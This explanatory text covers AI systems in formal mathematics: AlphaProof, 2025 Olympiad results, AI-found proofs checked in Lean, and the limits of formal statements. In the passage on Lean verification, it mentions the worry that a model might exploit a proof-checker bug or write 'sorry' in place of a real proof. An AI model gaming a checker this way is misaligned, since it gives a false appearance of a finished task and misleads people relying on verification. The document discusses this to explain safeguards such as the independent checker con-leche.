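Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, combines a neural network's guesses with Lean's checking. It needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model based on Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

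The network that proposes steps is a transformer with 3 billion weights. It first learned to predict the next token in code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Given the current assumptions and goals, it produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how much of the proof remains.

A search program runs these tactics in Lean. In the penguin proof, the network might suggest both "apply h1" and "apply h2" after the first line. The second fails because h2 concludes that something is a bird, and the goal is to show that x flies. Tactics that work lead to new positions, and the program spends most of its time on the most promising ones, much as a chess program does. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all. It rates such a position by the part that needs the most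 steps, so if one part needs 3 more steps and another needs 10, the position counts as 10 steps from a proof, rather than 13. This favors splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof then trains the network on the proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, and the improved network guides the next searches. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) with 300 search steps. Earlier versions couldn't do this even with far more searching, so the network's suggestions must have become much better. For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also generates variations, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying the original problem again.

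Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. A separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

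The system had advantages over the students. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved. Some problems required finding an answer as well as proving it, such as all functions with a certain property. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones, so Gemini's answers could be quite unreliable without affecting the final result.

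### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without corrections from a proof checker and within the students' limit of four and a half hours per session. Olympiad graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

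Seven specialists in formal mathematics acknowledge in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that models have since become good at both kinds of proof. Models can also translate long human proofs into Lean. People needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. Hales reports that in 2026 an Anthropic model formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, who had been working on his own formalisation, explains in *FLT* (2026) that the model followed a published account from 1995, so it was filling in a known argument.

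In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics. About 290 came with Lean code, according to Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so most had proofs in ordinary language only. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. Few people had studied the proofs closely, so this doesn't show how often they are wrong. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that when the papers came out, it seemed that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Its proof came with Lean code, but Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

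### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that Alpöge is a number theorist who works at Anthropic.

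Alpöge contributed the general approach, which was to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he identified the setting in which to try them. He credits Claude with many of the later steps, including some that astonished him, and with technical mastery of areas he didn't know well. This is one participant's account of a long collaboration, so it can't establish exactly who deserves credit for what, but it does show that Claude supplied essential ideas.

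Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof when he released it. A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he decided were too unreadable to post. He published only the 17 million lines of Lean code.

A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. The table combines their checks with those in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

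| What might have been wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis | Exact match |
| Part of the code doesn't work | Dozens of people compiled it | All 175,187 files compiled |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Lean listed the axioms it uses | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
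| A bug in the kernel lets a false step through | Separately written checkers examined the proof | Several accepted it |

The list of axioms matters because a Lean file can assume whatever it is supposed to prove. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that an author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which makes the goal disappear as if it had been proved. Either shortcut would show up in the list.

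The other checkers matter because the kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, partly in response. It has been formally proved never to accept a proof of a false statement, assuming that standard set theory is sound. It checked the entire proof of the Riemann hypothesis in just over three minutes.

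So software verified every step, and people verified that it was checking the right theorem, but no person had followed the whole argument. Mathematicians sometimes face a milder version of this when they check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had no answer.

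### An algorithm that people checked

Another major result appeared three days after the one on the Riemann hypothesis. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, gives a method that computer scientists had wanted for decades. Given a list of possible cables between towns and the cost of each, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. The method finds one without making random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the number of cables. Khanna, Putterman and Song checked the result themselves.

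Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. They therefore acted more like careful referees and editors than like Alpöge, who had chosen the approach before Claude completed it.

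In addition to the proof, a useful check would be to run the algorithm on millions of networks and compare its answers with those of an older, slower method. A wrong answer would reveal a mistake, but even if every answer were right, the test wouldn't prove that the algorithm is correct, or runs in linear time, for every network.

### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

A proof checker guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms, provided the checker works properly. It can't tell whether the formal theorem is the one that people care about. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

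for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is too weak would be more dangerous. If someone wrote "for some n ≥ 3" instead of "for all n ≥ 3", a proof for n = 3 would be enough, and mathematicians have had one since the 18th century. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless reader might take it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

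The Riemann hypothesis was a good case in this respect because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of it, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier. The statement is also short: for any complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s isn't −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s isn't 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The "+ 1" is there because n can be 0. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

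Other theorems are much harder to state. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, because a mistake in one definition would probably leave a group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition that let too much onto the list, since that would make the list easier to prove complete.

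Readers can also misunderstand what the code is for. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is on Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had verified the main result.

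### Subjects without a formal language

In law, medicine or history, most arguments have no formal version that software could check. Someone could translate a contract into logic and use Lean to check that a tenant who gives "reasonable notice" may leave, but Lean couldn't determine whether three weeks was reasonable. That depends on customs, earlier cases and the tenant's circumstances, and lawyers may disagree about it even when they agree on the facts.

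One alternative is to compare a model's final answers with known ones, which Hubert and colleagues mention as a common method in mathematics. It works wherever someone knows the answer, but it can reward bad reasoning. On the car wash question, for example, a model got credit for recommending driving, though its reason was that producing a walker's food causes pollution. A second model can instead compare the reasoning with an expert's, but that model can also be wrong, and a good argument may differ from the expert's.

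Pairs of questions, like the ones about the couch and the lamp, are often more informative. For example, cutting the tenant's notice from three weeks to three hours should change the answer, but changing the tenant's name shouldn't. Such tests can't verify every step as Lean does, so for important decisions, people still have to read the argument and check the facts it relies on.

### Are these models merely associative?

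The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that language models only recall what they have read. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis or found a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, so the models had no solution to remember. Relying only on resemblance to known proofs also seems unlikely to produce a long, correct argument, since even rare errors add up. A model that regularly writes such proofs must make very few mistakes or be able to find and correct them.

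Lean does much of the checking in AlphaProof. A network that proposed steps purely by association could still find proofs if it guessed well enough and Lean rejected its mistakes. AlphaProof's success is therefore good evidence that the whole system follows rules, but weaker evidence that the network does. The same limitation applies to Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, because Claude could have discovered its errors while writing the Lean code.

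The 2025 Olympiad results are better evidence about the models themselves than the research papers are, even though the Olympiad problems were much easier. The models had to notice their own mistakes because no proof checker caught them. The contest also had a fixed set of six new problems, so neither company could publish only its successes. With research papers, it's hard to know how many failed attempts came before each published proof.

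Association may still have an important part in finding these proofs. Alpöge describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a descendant of an argument that Stepanov used for a related problem, and seeing such a connection requires noticing a similarity. Human mathematicians also may try a method because a problem reminds them of another one. They then check whether the method applies, a step that a purely associative system would lack.

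A defender of the associative view could reply that the checking is also association, using very well-learned patterns. If those patterns apply to any items of the right form and reliably distinguish valid steps from invalid ones, they meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement for formal inference, and the disagreement is mostly about the word "association". Researchers would have to examine the models' internal computations during proof writing to learn whether they do this with something like the variables in Llama3-70B.
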